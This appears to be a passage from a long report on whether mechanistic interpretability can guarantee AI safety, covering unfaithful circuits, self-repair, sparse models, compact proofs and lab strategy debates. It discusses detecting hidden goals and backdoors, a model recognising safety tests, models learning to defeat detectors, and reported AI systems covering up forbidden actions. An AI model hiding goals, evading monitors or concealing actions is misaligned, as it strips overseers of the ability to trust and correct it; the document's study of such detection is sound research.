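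The calculation changes if the mechanism is spread out. If it has ten parts, each with an independent 30% chance of being in the examined region, the team has a 97% chance of seeing at least one but only about a six-in-a-million chance of seeing all ten. Spreading therefore makes the mechanism easier to detect if a single part looks suspicious, but harder if the parts look suspicious only when seen together.

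Barez and colleagues also ask readers to assume that someone can measure the 30%. But the share depends on whether one counts neurons, variance or performance, and these measures can differ widely, as they did for GPT-4's dictionary. The survey recommends that teams report exactly what they searched, for example the tenth of nodes and connections with the highest attribution scores. This makes the claim honest, but readers still need an estimate of q to judge how much assurance it provides.

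### When the explanation of the examined part is wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that the team understands the part it has examined. But an explanation can reproduce a model's activations without reproducing the way the model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this on a small logic network whose true circuit is known. Transcoders of the type used in Anthropic's attribution graphs could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour. The researchers also present evidence that this happens in real language models. A graph with this fault could show Dallas leading directly to Austin when the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. It could also omit the step an auditor would need to see to tell whether a model uses a hidden goal in reaching its answer.

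A circuit can also be incomplete even if it is sufficient for the examples researchers tested. In the Bird Labs model, which promoted a cloud provider to enterprise customers, a circuit could account for every answer on the free tier yet contain nothing about the hidden goal. It would pass any test that used only free-tier prompts.

A feature with a sensible label may not affect the model's output, and one with a harmless label may contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues describe a team that checks the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none causes deception, and concludes that safety training has worked. In the Bird Labs case, the latent that caused deception might have had a label like "cloud pricing", so the team would not have checked it.

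Researchers have had to revise their explanations of even very small networks. Some of these networks had learned the rule of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members. For example, the ways of shuffling five cards form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks using representation theory, which describes the members of a group as matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that included them.

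A guarantee depends on the claim that the explanation leaves nothing out. The evidence from this case suggests that claim would have been wrong in 2023 and again in 2024, although optimists can point out that the later work built on the earlier work instead of discarding it. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that several explanations can fit all the available observations, a problem known as non-identifiability.

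### Self-repair

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by switching it off. This can mislead them because other components sometimes compensate, an effect called self-repair. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a "negative head", which lowers the score of whatever the other heads favour, subtracts 1. The total is 2. When researchers switch off the first head, the negative head subtracts nothing, and a backup head that had been idle adds 1.5. The total falls only from 2 to 1.5, so the first head seems to matter much less than it does.

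A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model would change the answer. A safety team that removes a deception circuit could face this problem if a backup pathway then takes over. The commenter had once hoped that good arguments short of a proof would still be far more robust than the alternatives, but had become less optimistic, partly because of self-repair and negative heads.

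### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a much stricter test. Researchers state exactly what information each part of a circuit is supposed to carry. They then replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, and check whether the behaviour persists.

For example, a model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he". The proposed explanation is that one attention head passes on whether the name is male or female, and nothing else affects the prediction. To test this, researchers replace the head's output with its output for a prompt about Samuel, and replace everything else with activations from unrelated prompts, including some about women. If the explanation is right, the model should still predict "he". If the head also passes on something specific to Leo, or another pathway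 contributes, the prediction should get worse.

The usual score is the share of performance that remains in the test. If the loss is normally 0.2, rises to 0.7 when researchers scramble the activations freely, and is 0.5 in the test, the explanation recovers 40% of the difference. Redwood Research used the method to refine its explanations of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

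Causal scrubbing is good at exposing incomplete explanations, but passing it would not be a guarantee, because it still measures average performance on the prompts researchers sampled. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can think of, so they use weaker ones to make progress.

### Training models that are easier to explain

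Researchers could also change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

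The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

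The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another registers which kind it is. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a well-known circuit for indirect objects, the mechanism by which a small language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers did not try to explain the neurons. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also passed a slightly stricter test, because the researchers replaced everything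 outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, not just over prompts for the task. However, the new circuits came from models built to be easy to explain, not from an existing model like the one used in 2022.

Researchers used one of the new circuits to predict a failure that nobody had tested for. To detect whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tried long lists, both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made the predicted mistake. A safety team would want an explanation to reveal weaknesses like this one, which appeared on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

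Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so they consider it infeasible to train a sparse frontier model. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or training a sparse model to imitate a larger one on a narrow topic such as deception. In an early experiment on such imitations, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which then favoured the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect.

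Even in the small models, the circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to other parts of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes some progress on this by studying single weights instead of task-specific circuits. A substantial share of the nonzero weights were individually interpretable, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

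### A small circuit the model may not use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But pruning could also find a circuit for a task the model had no reason to have learned, such as predicting "is" after a prompt about a man and "when" after a prompt about a woman. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was correct more than 95% of the time, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

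Some nodes also changed function. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In another case, the full model attended to the name, while the pruned circuit spread attention evenly and relied on nodes that responded almost only to names.

A further experiment shows how non-identifiability could mislead an auditor. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". In every example used for pruning, the two people were of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right in 81% of cases when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits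 used only the second rule, which gives the wrong answer whenever the genders match. An auditor with one of these circuits would have had a small, readable explanation that was accurate on the pruning examples but wrong about how the full model chose the pronoun.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The replication also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes.

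A commenter who had seen similar problems suggested an adversarial test, in which researchers choose which nodes to keep and an optimisation procedure then searches for the combination of other nodes whose removal does the most damage. A circuit that works only because the effects of several removals happen to cancel out would fail this test. The search needs limits, though, because it can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

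### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof has to assume the strongest possible adversary, so everything left unexplained must be set to its worst possible value. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) constructed such proofs for networks that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. The networks had one layer, one attention head and no neurons of the usual kind. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starts.

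For each network *M*, they proved a statement of this form:

average over all inputs *t* of f(correct answer, M(t)) ≥ b

Here f is 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. The same method is infeasible for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens.

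Understanding the network makes the proof shorter. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Its output is a weighted average, so the researchers could show that the network is right on a mixed sequence if it is right on a set of simpler ones. For the sequence 9, 30, 40, 12, they check sequences that keep the maximum of 40 and the final 12 but fill the remaining places with, for example, only 9s or only 30s. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

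Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Going further than the cubic proof required them to simplify the network, and the guarantee became weaker:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group similar cases and assume the worst of each group | 70.2% | 2 million |
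| Also approximate two of the network's matrices by simpler ones | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the approximations leave out | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The cubic proof is the most encouraging result because it takes about four million times less computation than running every input, yet its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The researchers also found that, among proofs of the same kind, simplifications closer to what the network does gave tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, and mentions later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the method.

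The guarantee is still about average accuracy. With a bound of 95.3%, the network could be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the possible inputs, and a safety team might care about only one of them. The method can cover any formally specified property, but nobody has a formal specification of lying.

### Why small errors ruin large proofs

The last row of the table shows what can happen when a proof must cover the worst case for everything unexplained. Suppose 100 components each have an unexplained error of up to 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1, too little to change the answer. But unless researchers can prove that the errors cancel, they have to allow for all 100 pointing the same way. That worst-case total is 1.0, more than the lead, so the proof fails even though the network works.

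Depth makes this worse. If a proof has to allow for each layer doubling the error from the layer before, the allowance grows about a billionfold over 30 layers. Gross and colleagues saw a similar problem in a single-layer network. When they approximated several matrices separately and then multiplied the approximations, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting guarantee useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up. If so, researchers could understand every important mechanism in a model and still be unable to prove much about it. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case.

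### AlgZoo and the 432-parameter model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, has since pursued this weaker kind of assurance. Its researchers try to calculate from a network's weights how often it will be right, without running it on examples. The result, which they call a mechanistic estimate, can be wrong, unlike a proved bound, but the researchers don't have to assume that every unexplained error is as bad as possible.

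ARC's *AlgZoo*, which appeared in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. In the family ARC studied longest, a network takes a sequence of numbers and must output the position of the second-largest. The simplest version discussed has ten parameters and takes two numbers. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions the sign is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network is wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. Calculating the error rate from these facts takes a handful of operations and gives about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

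ARC also asks whether the explanation relies on too many coincidences. Each yes-or-no condition that the explanation needs the weights to meet adds one bit of "surprise". The ten-parameter explanation has 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and about 22 for the two near-equalities, for a total of about 40. If producing the network took roughly that much optimisation during training, nothing remains to explain. By this standard, ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters.

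The next network that ARC's researchers studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that two of its 16 neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. After the inputs 3 and 7, for example, one holds 3 and the other holds 4, the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. Three more neurons track similar quantities. But most of the other 11 have many connections that the researchers could not untangle, and they did not track the errors in their approximations. Commenters later described more of the neurons. One commenter found a simple formula that closely matched four of them, but called it far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

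ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and it expects fully understanding the network to be even harder. Large language models can easily do the network's task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to interpretability as a whole, because a safety team may need to understand only one mechanism in a large model. But the difficulty of explaining even this small network is discouraging for a team that wants to claim there is nothing else in the model.

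ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method that follows an approximate probability distribution through a network's layers instead of running the network on inputs. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. The results on rare events matter more for safety. A tester who tries a million inputs will usually miss a one-in-100-million event, but with a similar amount of computation the new method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%.

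It relies on the activations staying close to a bell curve, which training disrupts. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks, but deeper ones remain an open problem. To speed up progress, ARC ran a public contest on random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimambion Challenge is live* says these networks are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and gives a submission deadline of 17 October 2026. The long-term aim is to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in an unusual situation.

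### One layer of defence

None of this work gives a developer a guarantee about a frontier model. Nanda argued in May 2025 that no existing line of research, inside or outside interpretability, was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought that people who saw interpretability as the solution were applying their standards unevenly, because they rightly worried that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour but did not ask whether interpretability had equally serious flaws. Its tools miss things, there is no ground truth to check them against, and models may contain a long tail of messy special cases that nobody can fully describe.

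Nanda said he was not very confident in his forecast. He said that a large change in how developers train models, or the arrival of huge numbers of AI researchers, could prove him wrong. Weight-sparse training, published six months later, is such a change in training, but it is too expensive to use on the systems he was worried about.

He still wanted developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. A probe could screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Internal evidence could help even if it was no more accurate than behavioural tests, as long as the two failed in different cases.

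Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 50%. If their failures are independent, only 10% of dangerous models pass both. With the same 10% starting risk as before, and ignoring false alarms, a model that passes the behavioural tests has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, and passing the internal check as well lowers this to 1.1%. But if the internal check misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing. Evaluators therefore need to measure whether the failures are independent, especially since a model under pressure to look safe may learn to defeat a detector.

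In the 2024 backdoor experiment, a classifier that read activations could detect a trigger that behavioural tests might have missed. But on the free tier of the Bird Labs model, the probe failed in exactly the cases where the behaviour looked normal, so adding it to behavioural tests would not have helped.

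## Why did some teams change course while others kept the ambitious goal?

Researchers who agree that interpretability cannot yet guarantee a frontier model's safety still disagree about what to work on next, and in 2025 several of them published their reasons. By December 2026 the interpretability teams at two leading AI companies had turned from trying to explain whole models to more immediate safety problems, while other researchers still thought the original aim was worth pursuing.

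### An "MRI for AI" by 2027

Amodei made the most hopeful case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He argued that many of AI's risks arise because people don't understand how models work. Developers try to detect deception by talking to models, which he compared to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. At the time, nobody had solid evidence of a model deceiving people or seeking power in a real setting, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

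Amodei wanted a "brain scan" for models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked.

He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, several years ahead of his forecast. To gain time, he proposed that the United States restrict chip exports to China. If that gave American companies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most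 powerful systems.

The goal is more modest than the MRI comparison suggests. A tool that reliably detects most problems is a very broad detector with a measured error rate. It does not require a complete list of a model's features, let alone a proof.

Even so, Amodei's confidence depended heavily on recent progress continuing. He cited the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so those features may have covered only about 3% of them. He also acknowledged a gap between knowing a model's concepts and making the model safer. The medical comparison is also imperfect because a model, unlike a tumour, might learn to hide the problem if developers keep training it until its scan is clean.

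### Are neural networks too complex to explain?

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued almost the opposite in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They described neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts interact and the whole behaves in ways that aren't apparent from the parts. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own choices either. A driver may pick one parking space over another because of dozens of small influences without noticing any of them.

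Their second argument was that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to cover fully. A model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might have to fit into about a paragraph, or one kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If such a short description captured everything the model did, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and these will tend to be the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

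Hendrycks and Hiscott also thought the field had a poor record. They cited a 2021 study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when the researchers tried a different dataset. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. The parts they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

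The two writers recommended cutting resources for such research, though not ending all of it, and planning on the assumption that it would fail. They preferred representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns of activity across many neurons and change them, for example to make a model more honest or harder to attack, without tracing the computation that produces them.

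Part of this record has little to do with mechanistic interpretability. The AI Frontiers article counts saliency maps among the failures, but they highlight the parts of an input that matter to a model and do not try to reverse-engineer its computations. It also leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. The article's recommendation of simpler methods has held up better. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, four months after the article, a direction derived from two contrasting prompts worked at least as well as the sparse autoencoder latents.

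The argument about unusual cases is strong, but it applies to representation engineering too. A direction averaged over many examples is also a very short summary of a model. The probe for the Bird Labs model was nearly useless on the free tier, although it needed no account of the model's circuits. A model's complexity is therefore a reason to doubt guarantees from either approach. It does not show that studying patterns across many neurons will catch the rare failures that circuit analysis misses.

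In August 2025, Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, answered skeptical claims of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He prepared his replies for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic were organizing on the field's next five years. He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and he noted that biologists are not discouraged by their task.

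Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can record every activation and rerun the same computation with one number changed. But being able to inspect every part does not make the explanation any shorter, so this only partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts accepted that current kinds of explanation might prove inadequate and took this as a reason to look for better ones.

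Potts had a stronger reply to the charge that interpretability had produced nothing useful. The discovery of the circuit that continues repeated patterns led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Studies of how transformers keep track of word order helped make today's very long prompts possible. These examples show that analysis can improve models, although Potts used "interpretability" broadly, to include a lot of informal investigation.

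He conceded that he had no success story on safety. When GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, no one had used analysis of the model's internals to anticipate the problem or find the fix.

Potts also considered what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He would rely on large teams of people and AI systems to attack the model, and would invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. Anthropic faced such a case the following month, when Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests and the company's researchers examined its activations.

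### Starting from a problem instead of a method

Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published their pragmatic strategy on 1 December 2025. Their main priority was a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They wanted their research to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued work that would help if AGI came in two to five years. But they said they would want frequent evidence of progress even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and researchers easily fool themselves without feedback.

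Under their plan, a project starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would clearly help. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. If the North Star is to find hidden goals in future systems, the proxy task might be to find one that colleagues have planted in a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

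Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. They can also write the opening of the model's answer, for example "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Under this approach, which the team called minimalism, researchers should turn to complicated tools only after simpler ones have failed.

One project the team supervised shows how this works. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that developers cannot remove, such as signs that the model is in training. The researchers built a dataset in which every example contained such a cue, then tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning it. Several ideas failed, but removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning worked. This method can also prevent emergent misalignment.

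Google DeepMind said it changed course partly because ambitious work, including its own, had been disappointing. The team thought interpretability's successes had come from studying the clear, prominent structure in models. Models also seem to rely on a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which researchers had made little progress in understanding. The team was comfortable with strategies that ignored this tail or put limits on its effects. That is sensible for many practical tasks, but it means giving up on the strongest safety claims, because a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on those rules.

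The team could not rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with time and investment, and it did not want such work to stop. It wanted complete reverse-engineering to be one bet among several, and thought the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on a safety-related task. The post answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether the team was simply giving up, and explains that it had given up on full reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well. More controversially, the team wanted ambitious projects, too, to be judged on practical tasks instead of by how much they reduced approximation error.

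A commenter under the post objected that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. The Google DeepMind team had anticipated the objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field needed, but they expected there to be too much of it because it is what many researchers most enjoy.

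Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, because people mostly forget the curious researchers whose ideas led nowhere. DeepMind's own leading example, the Sonnet 4.5 work, supports the objection better. It began when Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that real people were using it. According to the post, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind researchers attributed his team's success partly to unusually good judgment and partly to its early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. They advised most others to limit free exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that would test what they had found.

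A second objection is that a proxy task can stop measuring what researchers care about. In its post, DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. DeepMind recommends checking regularly for such flaws, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, criticizes the post for not explaining when, how or by whom this should be done. Sonnet 4.5 shows why these checks matter, because its perfect score on its safety tests would have raised far less suspicion if the model had not kept mentioning the tests.

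### Understanding that outlasts today's models

Four days after DeepMind's post, Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He spoke for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team, and thanked Nanda and Lindsey for comments on a draft.

Gao's first argument was that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is wrong. He compared current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each run provides a little information, and the overall picture can mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thought understanding the mechanism would matter most when a model's behaviour fits more than one explanation, as it might if the model were scheming.

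Gao's second argument was that AGI will probably look very different from current models. He compared many pragmatic safety methods to repairing software by switching settings on and off until it works. People who do this don't know why the repair worked, so they can't tell when it will fail. Gao thought these methods would certainly break at some point, and that their users were hoping they would last long enough. Someone who understood why a method worked could better predict which changes would break it.

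DeepMind's researchers doubted this premise. They expected the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models fairly closely, at least if AGI came soon. They also thought that much interpretability work would not carry over to a different kind of AI, and that it was hard to predict which parts would. A full understanding of a small transformer could therefore become outdated too, although general lessons, such as how networks share neurons between features, might last longer.

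Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback, and he proposed two main measures. One is whether researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its description without making the model worse. The other is whether a proposed circuit passes causal scrubbing or some stricter successor. Neither would define complete understanding, but he noted that AI companies have made rapid progress towards AGI without defining it precisely.

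Tigges and colleagues later ran the first kind of test on their neuron descriptions, with partial success. This supports Gao's claim that researchers can measure progress, but it does not answer DeepMind's question of what a safety team could do with a better score.

Gao hoped to use such measures to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. Patterns found in that model could make the methods more efficient and help researchers extend them to GPT-2. Weight-sparse training could therefore be valuable even if nobody trains a frontier model that way. He admitted that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the potential benefit justified trying.

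One commenter replied that full human understanding was unattainable because AI systems absorb much of the world's enormous detail, more than any human could hold in mind. The commenter also doubted weaker aims, partly because of self-repair, and saw little reason to call the work "ambitious" instead of "pragmatic" if Gao would settle for good but imperfect answers.

Gao's measures avoid part of this problem, because a computer can test whether a million descriptions reproduce a model's behaviour without anyone keeping them all in mind. Deciding whether the described mechanisms are dangerous in combination is still difficult for the same reason. Even so, the practical disagreement was small. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects, wanted them to continue, and thought many were more likely than other work to apply to very different AI systems.

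Another commenter gave a reason for ambitious research that Gao had not stressed. Many pragmatic methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then suppress it. The harder developers try to suppress the signal, the more they reward a model for hiding it, which limits how useful these methods can become. Methods based on a deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder for a model to fool. This commenter considered a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, work that seems very limited today can still be worth funding.

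### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced its own change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, much sooner than the ten years DeepMind had allowed.

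Lindsey emphasized that the need for interpretability is growing. Companies rely heavily on reading what models write, including their reasoning, but models can increasingly work things out without writing them down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading a model's reasoning, the simplest method in DeepMind's toolkit, will become less reliable, and checks on activations will matter more.

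Real misbehaviour had also given the team more to investigate. When Amodei wrote his essay, there was no solid evidence of it from real settings. By late 2026, AI systems, including Claude, had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what had prompted its decision. Because they were trying to explain a particular incident, a partial answer could be useful even if they didn't understand most of the model.

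The team is also continuing basic research, including on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. Some of this work describes models at a higher level than individual features. Anthropic has reported, for example, that Claude has a kind of mental workspace, which holds thoughts that do not appear in its output. Researchers study it with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each number at one stage of a network would change each number at a later stage. The researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts to get a single linear map for each layer, which they use to read out the concepts represented there.

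Some positions add mostly noise to that average. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice this mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In the researchers' tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This kind of work is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended than cataloguing millions of latents is, but Anthropic's researchers have not accepted Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that looking for mechanisms is misguided.

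Anthropic has between a few weeks and a little over a year left to meet its 2027 goal, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. The published evidence suggests that the company has not met it yet. In AuditBench, for example, internal tools helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. Lindsey writes that it is urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations, which implies that a reliable detector is still some way off.

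Anthropic's change of priorities is consistent with Amodei's goal of a tool that could detect most problems. Monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not verbalise is a more direct route to such a tool than completing a dictionary. The team has moved away from the assumption that it should first understand the whole model. Amodei's longer-term forecast, of a true MRI for AI by 2035 at the latest, could still come true.

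Nanda's reaction to Cammarata's essay, which the Hindustan Times reported in October 2026, gave no sign that DeepMind would return to the ambitious goal. OpenAI has since brought in outside interpretability researchers for practical work, signing agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, including Goodfire, where Cammarata works. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. A company can evidently pursue a complete map of neural networks while selling or testing partial versions of it.

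### The premises behind the plans

The time available is perhaps the hardest premise to change. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Amodei considered this a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese companies at six to twelve months, less than the one or two years he had hoped to draw on in 2025. Delays of this length could help a team finish a monitor, but they make little difference to a research programme that needs a decade.

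Help from AI could shorten that decade. AI agents already run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, and DeepMind's team counted automated investigations among the field's achievements. But AI could also speed up the development of more capable models, so its help strengthens the case for ambitious work only if interpretability benefits more than the rest of AI research. People would also need a way to check the agents' explanations.

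| Premise | Favours pragmatic work | Favours ambitious work |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Dangerous systems could arrive within two to five years | There may be a decade or more, or developers may slow down |
| Value of partial understanding | Even a single steering vector can improve a safety test | Methods that nobody fully understands may fail on new kinds of AI |
| Cost of missing a rare failure | Acceptable if other safeguards are likely to catch it | Too high if one undetected failure could be catastrophic |
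| Expected help from AI researchers | Mostly faster audits and experiments on current models | Enough labour to map and check an entire model |

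## Why did the evidence not settle the dispute?

Most of these premises are about the future, so no experiment could have settled them by 2026. But researchers also drew different conclusions from results they all accepted. For example, they agreed that DeepMind's linear probe was better than its sparse autoencoder at recognising harmful requests, but disagreed about what this was evidence against.

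### What a failed test counts against

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation, because deriving a prediction from it requires further assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general. He argued that people can keep almost any belief if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs.

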